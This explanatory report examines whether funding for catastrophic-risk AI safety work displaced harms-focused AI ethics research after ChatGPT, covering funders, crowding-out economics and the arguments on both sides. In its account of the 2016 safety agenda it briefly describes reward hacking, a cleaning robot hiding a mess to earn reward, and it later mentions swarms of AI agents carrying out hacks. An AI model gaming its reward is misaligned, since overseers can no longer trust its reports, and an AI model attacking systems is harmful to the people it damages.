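# Did AI safety funding crowd out tech-ethics and harms-focused research after 2022?

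## The two research fields, their funders, and what crowding out means

Research on what can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into two fields. Harms-focused research covers damage AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and misinformation. It includes policy work and most of what people call AI ethics or tech ethics. Catastrophic-risk work, which its funders mostly call AI safety, concerns the risk that AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction.

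After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, work on catastrophic AI risks gained money, political access and press coverage. Researchers who study present harms said that these gains came at their expense. Others answer that the two fields draw on different donors, that concern about one risk raises concern about the other, or that company layoffs and government cuts caused the losses. Judging between these explanations requires knowing who funded each field before 2022, what changed afterwards, and what would have happened anyway.

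### Harms-focused research and its donors

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace both fields to older ideas in technology ethics, safety engineering, and science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. They say that two distinct fields emerged in the mid-2010s, when organisations began to use AI systems in earnest. Harms-focused research gained momentum as those systems produced harms that researchers could document.

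Much of the field's language comes from the civil rights movement. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that facial analysis software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She launched the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016. *Gender Shades*, her paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial products from IBM, Microsoft and others misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The League warns that trusting machines to be neutral could undo gains of the civil rights movement.

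Within computing, the field's main venue is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), first held in 2018. Fairness researchers look for bias in data and models, and accountability researchers ask which person or institution should be held responsible for a harm. Transparency researchers try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect.

A few small institutes brought this research into public debate. danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher, founded Data & Society in New York in 2013. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google opened the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017. They partnered with the American Civil Liberties Union and put the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund on their advisory board, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. Gebru started the Distributed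 AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after Google forced her out of its Ethical AI team.

Large American foundations with broad social aims paid for much of this work, and technology companies also funded it at the start. Data & Society's *Funder List* includes only Microsoft and its research arm for 2013. The Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Sloan and Gates foundations joined in 2014, along with George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. Ford and MacArthur appear on the list in most years, while Microsoft does not appear after 2017. MacArthur gave $1.2 million in two early grants, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society*.

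AI Now's donors overlapped with these. Luminate's *The AI Now Institute* records a grant of $1.5 million in 2017, over 44 months. Luminate grew out of the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative watchdog group, adds Ford and Open Society. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021) credits Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and the Kapor Center. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, a AI ethics group* (2021) puts DAIR's funding at $3.7 million and includes the Rockefeller Foundation among the donors. The Algorithmic Justice League thanks Ford and MacArthur, and the Rockefeller Foundation presents it as a grantee, but neither gives dates, so it is unclear how much of that money came before 2022.

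In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and others set up a $27 million fund for this purpose alone, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (Omidyar Network, *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions*, 2017). Its first grants went to nine organisations and concentrated on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles (MIT Media Lab, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*). Caribou Digital (2022), the consultancy that evaluated the initiative, counted about $23 million in awards to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022.

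The initiative was already close to running out of money in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, although Data & Society still lists the fund as a donor for 2024. A drop in harms-focused grants after 2022 could therefore be partly due to the fund winding down as planned.

Tech-ethics researchers were also uneasy about donors before their quarrel with AI safety. In a 2021 op-ed that Tech Brew quotes, Gebru wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control large-scale philanthropy, and that antagonising a funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. Data & Society acknowledges in its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) that relying on charitable giving carries risks for the integrity and viability of its work.

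### Catastrophic-risk work and its donors

Catastrophic-risk work began outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at any mental task. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that by 2005 the institute had turned to the danger that such a system might kill everyone. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject into academia through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized it.

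MIRI and Bostrom's institute wrote mostly in the abstract about agents far cleverer than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, turned the worry into a programme that machine-learning researchers could pursue. It set out five problems, most easily pictured with a cleaning robot:

- negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter;
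- reward hacking: it covers up the mess, since its reward depends on seeing no mess;
- scalable oversight: its owner cannot check every decision, so it must learn from occasional feedback;
- safe exploration: it should try out new mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in a socket;
- robustness to distributional shift: what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The field's early money came from a few technology investors. Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. That same year, Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to start OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

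Effective altruism (EA) then became the main channel. It tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The news agency AFP, in an explainer published in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that distance does not weaken the duty to save a life. From 2007, the movement's first institutions compared charities and raised money to fight global poverty. Many members later took up longtermism, a philosophy centred on the future of humanity, and EA added global catastrophic risk to its causes, alongside poverty and farm animals.

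Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started an AI programme in 2016 at Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its money. Coefficient Giving soon became the field's largest funder, with about $330 million in grants by 2023 on Campos and Schiff's count. Thiel, Musk and Coefficient Giving are not named among Data & Society's donors from 2013 to 2024, though a few of the institute's donors are anonymous.

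The labels for both fields are rough. People in each are interested in privacy, manipulation, misinformation and independent auditing, and Campos and Schiff caution that any broad description of the two communities misdescribes many of their members. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted conference papers by keyword and found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. That threshold is low, since one ethics term among many safety papers makes an author "mixed", but many researchers clearly do work on both. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 experts using four finer categories (technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative) to avoid leaving out people who don't fit the usual two labels well.

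The two fields still explain failure differently, and they would spend new money differently as a result. People in catastrophic-risk work tend to see a system with the wrong objective, while people in harms-focused research tend to see an institution using software to repeat and enlarge an old injustice.

### November 2022 to November 2023

The events that both sides argue over took place within about a year.

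- November 2022: FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. Bankman-Fried was EA's best-known new donor, and his Future Fund had begun making large grants for catastrophic-risk work that same year. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the month.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed it.
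- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, left Google and spoke publicly about his fears. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies signed.
- November 2023: the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with an agenda that itself became a matter of dispute.

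Catastrophic-risk work thus lost FTX, a major donor, in the same month that ChatGPT made its subject famous. This makes 2022 an awkward baseline for measuring changes in funding, because FTX money had raised the catastrophic-risk total before it disappeared, and the Ethics and Governance of AI initiative, which funded ethics work, was winding up.

Campos and Schiff also describe a large shift in AI safety from technical research towards policy after ChatGPT, with Coefficient Giving rapidly expanding its governance grants. Harms-focused researchers had already worked on policy for years and had done well. By Campos and Schiff's account, government AI strategies routinely contained long sections on ethics. Before 2023, the two fields had fewer occasions to compete for officials' time.

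### What crowding out means

The term "crowding out" comes from public economics, where it refers more narrowly to private donors giving less to a charity because the government gives it a grant. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) sets out the simplest theory, in which donors care only about their own consumption and how much the charity has to spend. They don't mind whether their money reaches the charity as a gift or as a tax, so if the government taxes them $100 to fund the charity, they give $100 less, and crowding out is complete. Most real donors also get some pleasure or standing from giving, which economists call warm glow, so the grant displaces only part of their gifts.

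Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, measured crowding out with tax returns from more than 8,000 American charities, mostly in social services, for 1985 to 2002. An extra $1,000 in government grants reduced private donations by $727, because the charities cut their fundraising. They spent $137 less on it and lost $772 in donations as a result. At a constant level of fundraising, donors gave about $45 more, perhaps because a grant is a sign of quality. *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (2003), an earlier study by Andreoni and Payne of arts and social-service charities, also found that charities with new grants do less fundraising.

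In Andreoni's survey of the evidence, estimates of crowding out range from about 50% in an early American study to nearly 100% in Canada. Lottery grants in the United Kingdom, by contrast, seem to have drawn in other income. This effect, which economists call crowding in, appears clearest for small charities.

Crowding out is hard to detect when the same event raises both kinds of funding. After a hurricane, for example, governments and private donors both give more to the Red Cross, so a simple comparison would show grants and gifts rising together and miss any displacement. ChatGPT was a similar shock because it raised interest in every sort of AI risk at once. A rise in both harms-focused and catastrophic-risk income after 2022 would therefore not by itself rule out crowding out. Andreoni and Payne dealt with this problem by finding outside factors that changed grants without directly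 changing donations. It is hard to think of a comparable factor for AI philanthropy.

In the dispute about AI, "crowding out" has a broader meaning, because it involves two different fields and more than money. Here it means that harms-focused research ends up with less money, staff, influence or attention than it would have had if catastrophic-risk work had not grown.

Studies of competing causes are the closer parallel for funding, and they give little support to the idea that total giving is fixed. *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2021) found that deadly tornadoes raised household giving elsewhere in the same state by about $2 million per death, without reducing gifts to charities where those donors lived. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) found that big fundraising appeals increased gifts to the charity making the appeal and brought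 forward gifts to other charities, which then received less later. Both studies are about many donors responding to emergencies or appeals. A foundation that sets its technology budget a year ahead has much less room to give more to everyone, so a fixed total is a more plausible assumption within a single foundation than across all donors.

People who say that safety money crowded out ethics may be making any of three claims:

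1. Harms-focused income fell.
2. Harms-focused research lost share, that is, its portion of the combined total fell.
3. Harms-focused income is lower than it would have been without the growth of catastrophic-risk work.

Only the third is crowding out, and either of the others can be true without it. Testing for it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the AI safety funding, which nobody can observe.

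Suppose, as an invented example, that annual funding for harms-focused research rises from $60 million to $80 million while funding for catastrophic-risk work rises from $40 million to $200 million. The first claim is false, because harms-focused funding has grown by a third. The second is true, because its share of the total has fallen from 60% to 29%. The third can't be judged from these figures alone, because it depends on how much harms-focused research would otherwise have received. If that was $100 million, then $20 million was displaced, or 12.5 cents for each of the 160 million extra dollars that went to catastrophic-risk work.

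With the same observed figures, other assumptions about the counterfactual give other answers:

| Harms-focused income had catastrophic-risk work not grown (invented) | Effect on harms-focused income | Per extra safety dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | $20m lost | 12.5 cents lost |
| $80m | none | none |
| $70m | $10m gained | 6.25 cents gained |

The bottom row shows crowding in, where the two concerns would be complements and more of one would bring more of the other. The top row, which treats them as substitutes, also shows why the two sides can see the same loss differently. A loss of 12.5 cents per dollar sounds small to a safety donor, but it would have taken a fifth of harms-focused research's potential income, because the safety field is so much larger.

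Catastrophic-risk donors already debate whether their own grants made a difference. Coefficient Giving once gave OpenAI $30 million, and critics inside the movement say the grant sped up a dangerous race. Campos and Schiff report that defenders think OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. Neither side can observe what would have happened without the grant, and the same limit applies to claims about whether safety funding crowded out harms-focused research.

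### How displacement could happen

Estimates of what would have happened without the growth in catastrophic-risk work are more believable when they explain how that growth could have hurt harms-focused research. There are five plausible ways it could have done so.

1. The same donor switches. A foundation that paid for research on bias moves part of that budget to extinction risk. This is the easiest route to check, because many foundations publish their grants.
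2. New donors choose one field. Someone who became rich or worried after ChatGPT gives only to catastrophic-risk work. Harms-focused research loses by this only if the donor would otherwise have given to it, and a person who came to the subject through fear of extinction might have given to pandemic prevention, or kept the money.
3. Policymakers' time runs short. A legislative committee has a limited number of witness seats and a minister's office has few staff. Competition is likely to be sharper here than over money, since nobody can add hours to the week. Yet a scare about extinction might also persuade a legislature to create a committee on AI that then takes up discrimination.
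4. Journalists' attention runs short. A story about the end of the world may take the space of one about a faulty welfare algorithm, or it may lead an editor to hire an AI reporter who goes on to write both.
5. Researchers change topic. A doctoral student who would have studied fairness takes a fellowship in AI safety, or an established group rewrites its proposals to suit the new money. Since so many people already work on both, some of this movement will be a change of label only.

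Andreoni and Payne's results are a reason to look beyond the first two routes. In their data, nearly all the crowding out came from how charities responded to new money, which a study of donors' choices alone would have missed.

Layoffs of ethics teams and cancelled government grants reduce the resources for harms-focused research, but they count as crowding out only if the growth of catastrophic-risk work helped cause them, for instance if a company closed an ethics team because it had decided to hire safety researchers instead.

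## The case that safety funding displaced harms-focused research

The researchers who make this complaint write about distraction and about whose warnings reporters and ministers take seriously, and few of them call it crowding out.

When Strickland asked about superintelligent AI in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini answered that the "x-risk" that concerns her is the risk of being "excoded". As she explained to Syed (2023) in *'Unmasking AI' and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, "the excoded" is her term for people harmed by AI. Her example is Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant because facial recognition software had misidentified her. Woodruff had contractions in a holding cell. The same department had made the same kind of mistake with Robert Williams three years earlier.

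Meredith Whittaker, by then president of the Signal Foundation, made a similar point in May 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, said on CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Whittaker replied that present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers, and that Hinton meant those harms did not threaten his own existence. She said that the people who raised specific concerns earliest were mostly women, particularly women of colour, and that they were easy to ignore.

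Critics make four claims, any of which could be true without the others. They say that a few very rich donors set the research agenda, that speculative risks take regulators' time away from provable harms, that companies benefit from talk of extinction because it postpones their liability, and that one community took over the word "safety", so other people's work no longer counts as safety.

### Rich donors and the research agenda

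The complaint about donors predates the boom that followed ChatGPT. In November 2022, Gebru argued in the WIRED article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"* that EA was shaping AI research and creating a race to build harmful systems.

In March 2023, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They rejected the idea that society should adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals", and objected to leaving decisions to academics, whom they called "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" (DAIR, 2023). They wanted a say for gig workers, migrants at digital borders, and the people traumatised by filtering chatbots' output. The institute did depend on a very rich man, Elon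 Musk, whose foundation was its largest listed donor in 2021, at about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

Some people who want the safety movement to succeed accept part of this argument. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes years of closed-door discussion among researchers, executives and policymakers, in which money and private meetings mattered more than the public.

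Still, a handful of donors can steer one field without drawing money or researchers away from another. Gebru's argument about a race concerns a harm other than displacement. If EA money sped up the building of harmful systems, harms-focused researchers would have more damage to study with the same funding.

### Regulators' time

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* gave the complaint its best-known wording, urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in Price and Connelly, *Nature and the Machines*, 2023). It called "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. A few weeks earlier, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had argued in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people AI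 already affects.

In the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech moves fast. DC doesn't*, managing director Sarah Myers West said that fear of future harms can distract from the many things Congress could do immediately. Senator Chuck Schumer was then preparing AI legislation, and his office had not yet consulted AI Now. She was disappointed by his emphasis on audits, which would leave poorly funded third parties to police some of the world's richest companies.

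Harms-focused researchers did get some of the senators' time. Data & Society's *Written Statement US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) records that the organization's director, Janet Haven, spoke at a Senate forum that December. The session was about "risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios", and Haven argued that the best way to prepare for future risks is to deal with present harms. This fits the critics' account only in part, because Haven was included, although the session was not about the present harms she wanted addressed.

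It is also unclear whether safety organisations displaced critics as witnesses in Congress. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This suggests that critics competed mainly with companies for the chance to testify, though safety donors had other ways to reach Congress, such as paying for fellows in its offices.

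Buolamwini's own account complicates the claim further. When she started in 2015, she told Syed, people's eyes glazed over if she mentioned AI bias. By November 2023, AI governance was a top federal and international priority. She praised the European Union's planned limits on live facial recognition and an American executive order that included protection from algorithmic discrimination. But she found that most discussions left out redress for people whom AI had already harmed. So governments were taking an interest in discrimination in the same year as the extinction warnings. The claim about regulators' time holds only if governments would have adopted further measures, perhaps on redress, had they heard less about extinction.

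### Companies and postponed liability

According to the reply to the pause letter, accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". In a story where AI decides to kill everyone, the blame falls on the machine, and the harm is still in the future, so nobody can sue over it yet. Myers West said in the AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future", although faulty predictive policing and biased facial recognition exist now.

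Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* adds that a future threat is useful to a company because it is impossible to disprove. Altman signed the statement on extinction soon after he suggested that European regulation might force OpenAI to leave the continent. The European proposals concerned copyright, privacy and police use of AI. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish why he signed.

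Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises a TIME essay in which Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now criticised people who claim that future AI is dangerous enough to need regulation while existing harms need none. She argued that if governments cannot prevent algorithmic discrimination or cheaply produced disinformation today, they are badly prepared to trace and control larger harms.

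People who suspect the companies' motives do not always support harms-focused research. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also called those who warn of extinction unscientific, and warned that the rules they favor could create a cartel of government-approved AI vendors. According to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized. It's worse than that* (2023), he concluded that everyone should build AI as fast as possible.

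This claim has the weakest connection to philanthropy of the four. A chief executive can talk about extinction whether or not a foundation has paid anyone to study it. Safety funding is responsible only if it made such talk more credible, for example by paying for research that executives could cite, and if legislators then put off liability rules they would otherwise have passed.

### The word "safety"

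Safety engineering is older than either AI field, and Data & Society points out that it has long included studying a machine together with the organisation that runs it, the people who work on it and the people it affects. Critics call this a sociotechnical approach, and they say that "AI safety" came to mean something much narrower.

In November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, acknowledged that many people welcomed this, but he worried that her speech still anchored policymaking to "safe AI". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on an ethnography of the safety community, says that much research and policy treats safety as the technical problem of aligning AI with human wishes. On that view the danger is inherent in the machine,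 whatever people use it for, so someone who studies how a welfare office misuses an ordinary program is not working on safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) agrees that people have historically treated bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to the subject, and proposes judging all work against harm from AI on its merits.

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* challenges the narrow meaning of safety by returning to the 2016 paper that used a cleaning robot as its example. It examines real AI failures instead, and argues that researchers should identify safety problems from such cases, including errors in ordinary engineering practice and effects on people outside the laboratory.

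The best-known statement of this argument is "AI safety on whose terms?", which the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published in *Science* in July 2023. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda, despite the money companies and governments had put into it, could not answer questions about who holds AI companies accountable or how to govern such a powerful technology. Data & Society's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* quotes their claim that "only a sociotechnical approach" can truly limit AI's current and potential dangers.

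Lazar and Nelson want to change AI safety rather than abandon it. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes their *Science* article as a call for more and broader safety work. That November he helped organise a meeting where safety and fairness researchers discussed how to reduce present and future harms, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* takes up their argument and finds considerable overlap between the two sides' goals.

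Officials were already using the critics' vocabulary. The American standards agency NIST called AI systems "inherently socio-technical" in January 2023, and a year later the British government said that its AI Safety Institute would need "sociotechnical infrastructure". An American advisory committee recommended that the US institute treat safety as a broad field that includes societal concerns. Agencies can easily adopt a word, though. The critics' claim about the term "safety" is evidence of displacement only if the label determined who got a job, a grant or a hearing.

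### How finite attention could cause displacement

Most critics say that attention has moved but don't explain how. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, sets out a mechanism. Three of its four authors are academics in Montreal, and the other is a vice president at Google. They accept that most people who warn of extinction are sincere, but think these people have not considered the side effects of their warnings. Their argument has four steps, and each depends on a further assumption.

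1. Capacity is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can consider only so many risks, and funders pay for what they rank highest. For harms-focused research to lose, the limit has to apply to AI as a subject. The essay also names climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration as problems that extinction could push aside. If the new interest in AI came at their expense, harms-focused research need not have lost anything.
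2. People take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to gather around one topic. This hurts harms-focused research if people copy an interest in extinction specifically. If they copy an interest in AI, it helps. Richards and colleagues themselves allow that talk of rogue AI can draw policymakers and the public to AI safety, although they fear it may backfire.
3. Extinction distorts priorities, because a loss that large seems to outweigh any likelier harm. The essay compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Institutions would have to reason in this way, and two of the essay's own examples suggest that they often don't. The world spends little on deflecting asteroids, and most AI researchers continue to build AI.
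4. Remedies for extinction do not help with present harms and may obstruct them. A ban on releasing models openly might suit a fear of rogue AI, but it could also hinder transparency or protect monopolies. This step requires little overlap between the remedies. The essay concedes some, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and detecting systems that manipulate people.

Richards and colleagues then claim that giving priority to extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention cannot explain this asymmetry, because an hour that a legislator spends on bias is also an hour not spent on extinction. The asymmetry depends instead on their argument that AI could not wipe out humanity without first passing visible checkpoints, such as fully automated supply chains or control of weapons of mass destruction, and that work on today's problems protects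 people at those checkpoints. Anyone who expects a catastrophe with little warning will think that giving priority to known harms can also impair work on extinction.

The essay contains no figures on grants, laws or press coverage. It explains how displacement could happen, and leaves open whether it did.

### The dispute in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. The press covered the story extensively, and critics again complained about whom journalists believe.

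Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", the British magazine Prospect reports. According to the magazine, industry insiders are believed too readily, while editors ignore critics or label them sceptics. Jack Stilgoe of University College London warns in the same article that regulating a "future fantasy" means giving up on governing existing technology.

In "A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?", an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that warnings of extinction can be sincere, wrong and bad for AI safety all at once. As evidence, they compare the coverage of two news stories. Over the summer, it emerged that swarms of AI agents had carried out hacks, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a sign of a well-grounded danger. The hacks got a few headlines, orders of magnitude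 less attention than Coxon's resignation received later.

This comparison shows what the press prefers, but it is weak evidence of displacement. The hacks became public before Coxon resigned, so his story could not have displaced coverage of them at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor also give other reasons for the thin coverage: hacks are in the news every day, these did no known harm to ordinary people, and only about half a percent of Americans tell Gallup that AI or computers are the most important issue. The neglected subject, large-scale cyberattack, is also one that many safety donors would count as their own concern.

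Narayanan and Kapoor differ sharply from other critics on whether catastrophic risk deserves more money. They say governments drastically underinvest in protection against it, and they credit EA with championing pandemic preparedness, which a 2019 report priced at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. But they reject EA's extension of that reasoning to human extinction from AI. In its 2023 reply, DAIR gave EA no such credit and called longtermism a dangerous ideology.

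The critics also disagree about AI itself. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said her main interest was the "eugenics angle" of the movement to build AGI. Richards and colleagues complain that many people in AI ethics dismiss progress in AI generally. They call AI's carbon emissions minuscule compared with those of the wider economy, whereas Wachter and Mittelstadt list AI's environmental damage among the harms that talk of extinction obscures.

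If safety donors adopted the broad definition of safety that Lazar and Nelson propose, their growing budgets could pay for harms-focused research. But a broader definition would not address Gebru's main objection, which is that the project of building general AI is itself the problem.

### What displacement would look like

If growth in catastrophic-risk work displaced harms-focused research, the losses should come after that growth and should be largest where the new money or attention was greatest. Cuts that hit both fields alike would suggest another cause. More specific patterns should appear in each area:

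| Area | Expected if displacement happened | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Foundations that paid for harms-focused research before 2022 cut it as they take up catastrophic risk, or new donors choose safety over ethics after considering both | The earlier donors keep paying, and safety money comes from people with no interest in funding ethics |
| Policy | Proposals on discrimination, surveillance and labour stall once extinction reaches the agenda, especially where safety-funded staff and witnesses are active | Legislatures take up both subjects, or the proposals stall where safety groups have little presence |
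| Attention | Coverage of present harms falls in the weeks when stories about extinction peak | Coverage of present harms holds steady or rises in those weeks |
| Careers | Fairness researchers, and students who would have joined them, change subject where safety grants and fellowships are available | Researchers adopt safety vocabulary but continue the same work, or leave because their employer closed the team |

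## The case that it did not

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the complaint about distraction as a formal argument to test each step. One step is the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI.

They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and suggest more simply that ChatGPT attracted the money and faster development then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk had attracted investment, some of that money could have gone to work on present harms. One of the authors, Risto Uuk, is at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. Investment in AI products is also weak evidence about grants. The objection still matters, because two changes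 that follow the same event may be otherwise unrelated.

Some defenders of catastrophic-risk work deny that it took anything from harms-focused research. Others don't deny this, but think a shift of resources was right.

### Separate donors

Donors who came to AI safety through effective altruism would probably not have funded harms-focused research instead. They were more likely to consider giving to global poverty, farm animals or pandemics, so on this argument their grants took no money away from harms-focused research.

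This argument is stronger because a few people supply much of the money for AI safety. *Closing the Gap*, an essay in a personal newsletter, puts outside funding for the field at $110–130 million in 2024. It attributes about 60% of that to Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz and Tuna fund, though its own figures for that funder, $50–63 million, come to 57% at most. The second-largest funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. If Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn would never have paid for research on biased software, a large part of the safety money was never available to that field.

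However, technology donors, including Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, had funded harms-focused research before. An engineer or founder who became interested in AI only after ChatGPT might have funded either field, depending on who approached them first. By then, catastrophic-risk work had training programmes, fellowships and many organisations ready to take donations. The argument that the two fields had separate donors is therefore strong for people who had chosen their cause before 2022 and much weaker for those who arrived later.

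Groups with separate donors can still compete for the same audience. A foundation that has never considered a grant to Data & Society can fund a policy institute whose staff call the same Senate offices and reporters as Data & Society's staff. Campos and Schiff attribute some of the resentment between the fields to "contestation over public attention and funding", and evidence that the fields had different donors addresses only the complaint about funding.

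### Whether alarm spreads

Häggström (2024) explains in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* why more attention for one subject need not mean less for another. He is a mathematician who has tried to work in both fields, though he says his heart is mostly with safety. He imagines two neighbouring fields, A and B, which together make up C. If the attention available to C is fixed, B loses whatever A gains. But a scare about A may bring new attention to C as a whole, and some of that will reach B.

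Bias and surveillance get more attention whenever total attention to AI grows by more than attention to extinction does. Suppose a scare about extinction leads a legislative committee to spend fifteen more hours a year on AI, ten of them on extinction. Bias and surveillance then gain five hours. If the scare adds only six hours in total and extinction still takes ten more, they lose four.

Häggström says the question is empirical and still open, and he cites two early studies that tentatively suggest attention to AI safety also helps AI ethics. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023, after that spring's open letters, although other events could explain the gain. The other was a survey experiment in which people who first answered questions about AI safety gave more support to policies against AI bias. It had only 82 respondents, and the effect was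 clear on just one of its measures. Much larger experiments have since found that warnings of extinction do not reduce concern about present harms. But survey respondents can worry about another risk without giving anything up, so these findings may not apply to ministers, who have limited time.

Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, although he had expected each side to accuse the other of taking all the attention. Geoffrey Hinton called replacement by a more intelligent machine a more serious threat than bias, but he said in the same sentence that bias needs urgent attention. Häggström accuses Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres of omitting that qualification when they quoted Hinton. The imbalance in these calls is weak evidence about displacement. The same pattern would appear if the critics were right, because a field that is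 gaining money and access has little reason to complain.

Some defenders of the spillover view compare AI with policing, and argue that a newspaper that investigates police incompetence will probably become more interested in police corruption too. A critic who considers extinction a fantasy would reject the comparison, because police incompetence is a real problem. She sees herself as trying to report real harms while everyone else wants to discuss an imaginary one, and she doesn't want her work associated with it, even if the association brings her more readers.

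Others argue that AI ethicists may have no reason to complain about warnings of extinction, since campaigners against overfishing and habitat loss seldom accuse people who warn of climate catastrophe of distracting the public. But environmentalists may complain less simply because hardly any of them dismiss the risk from climate change, whereas many AI researchers who care about bias dismiss the risk of extinction.

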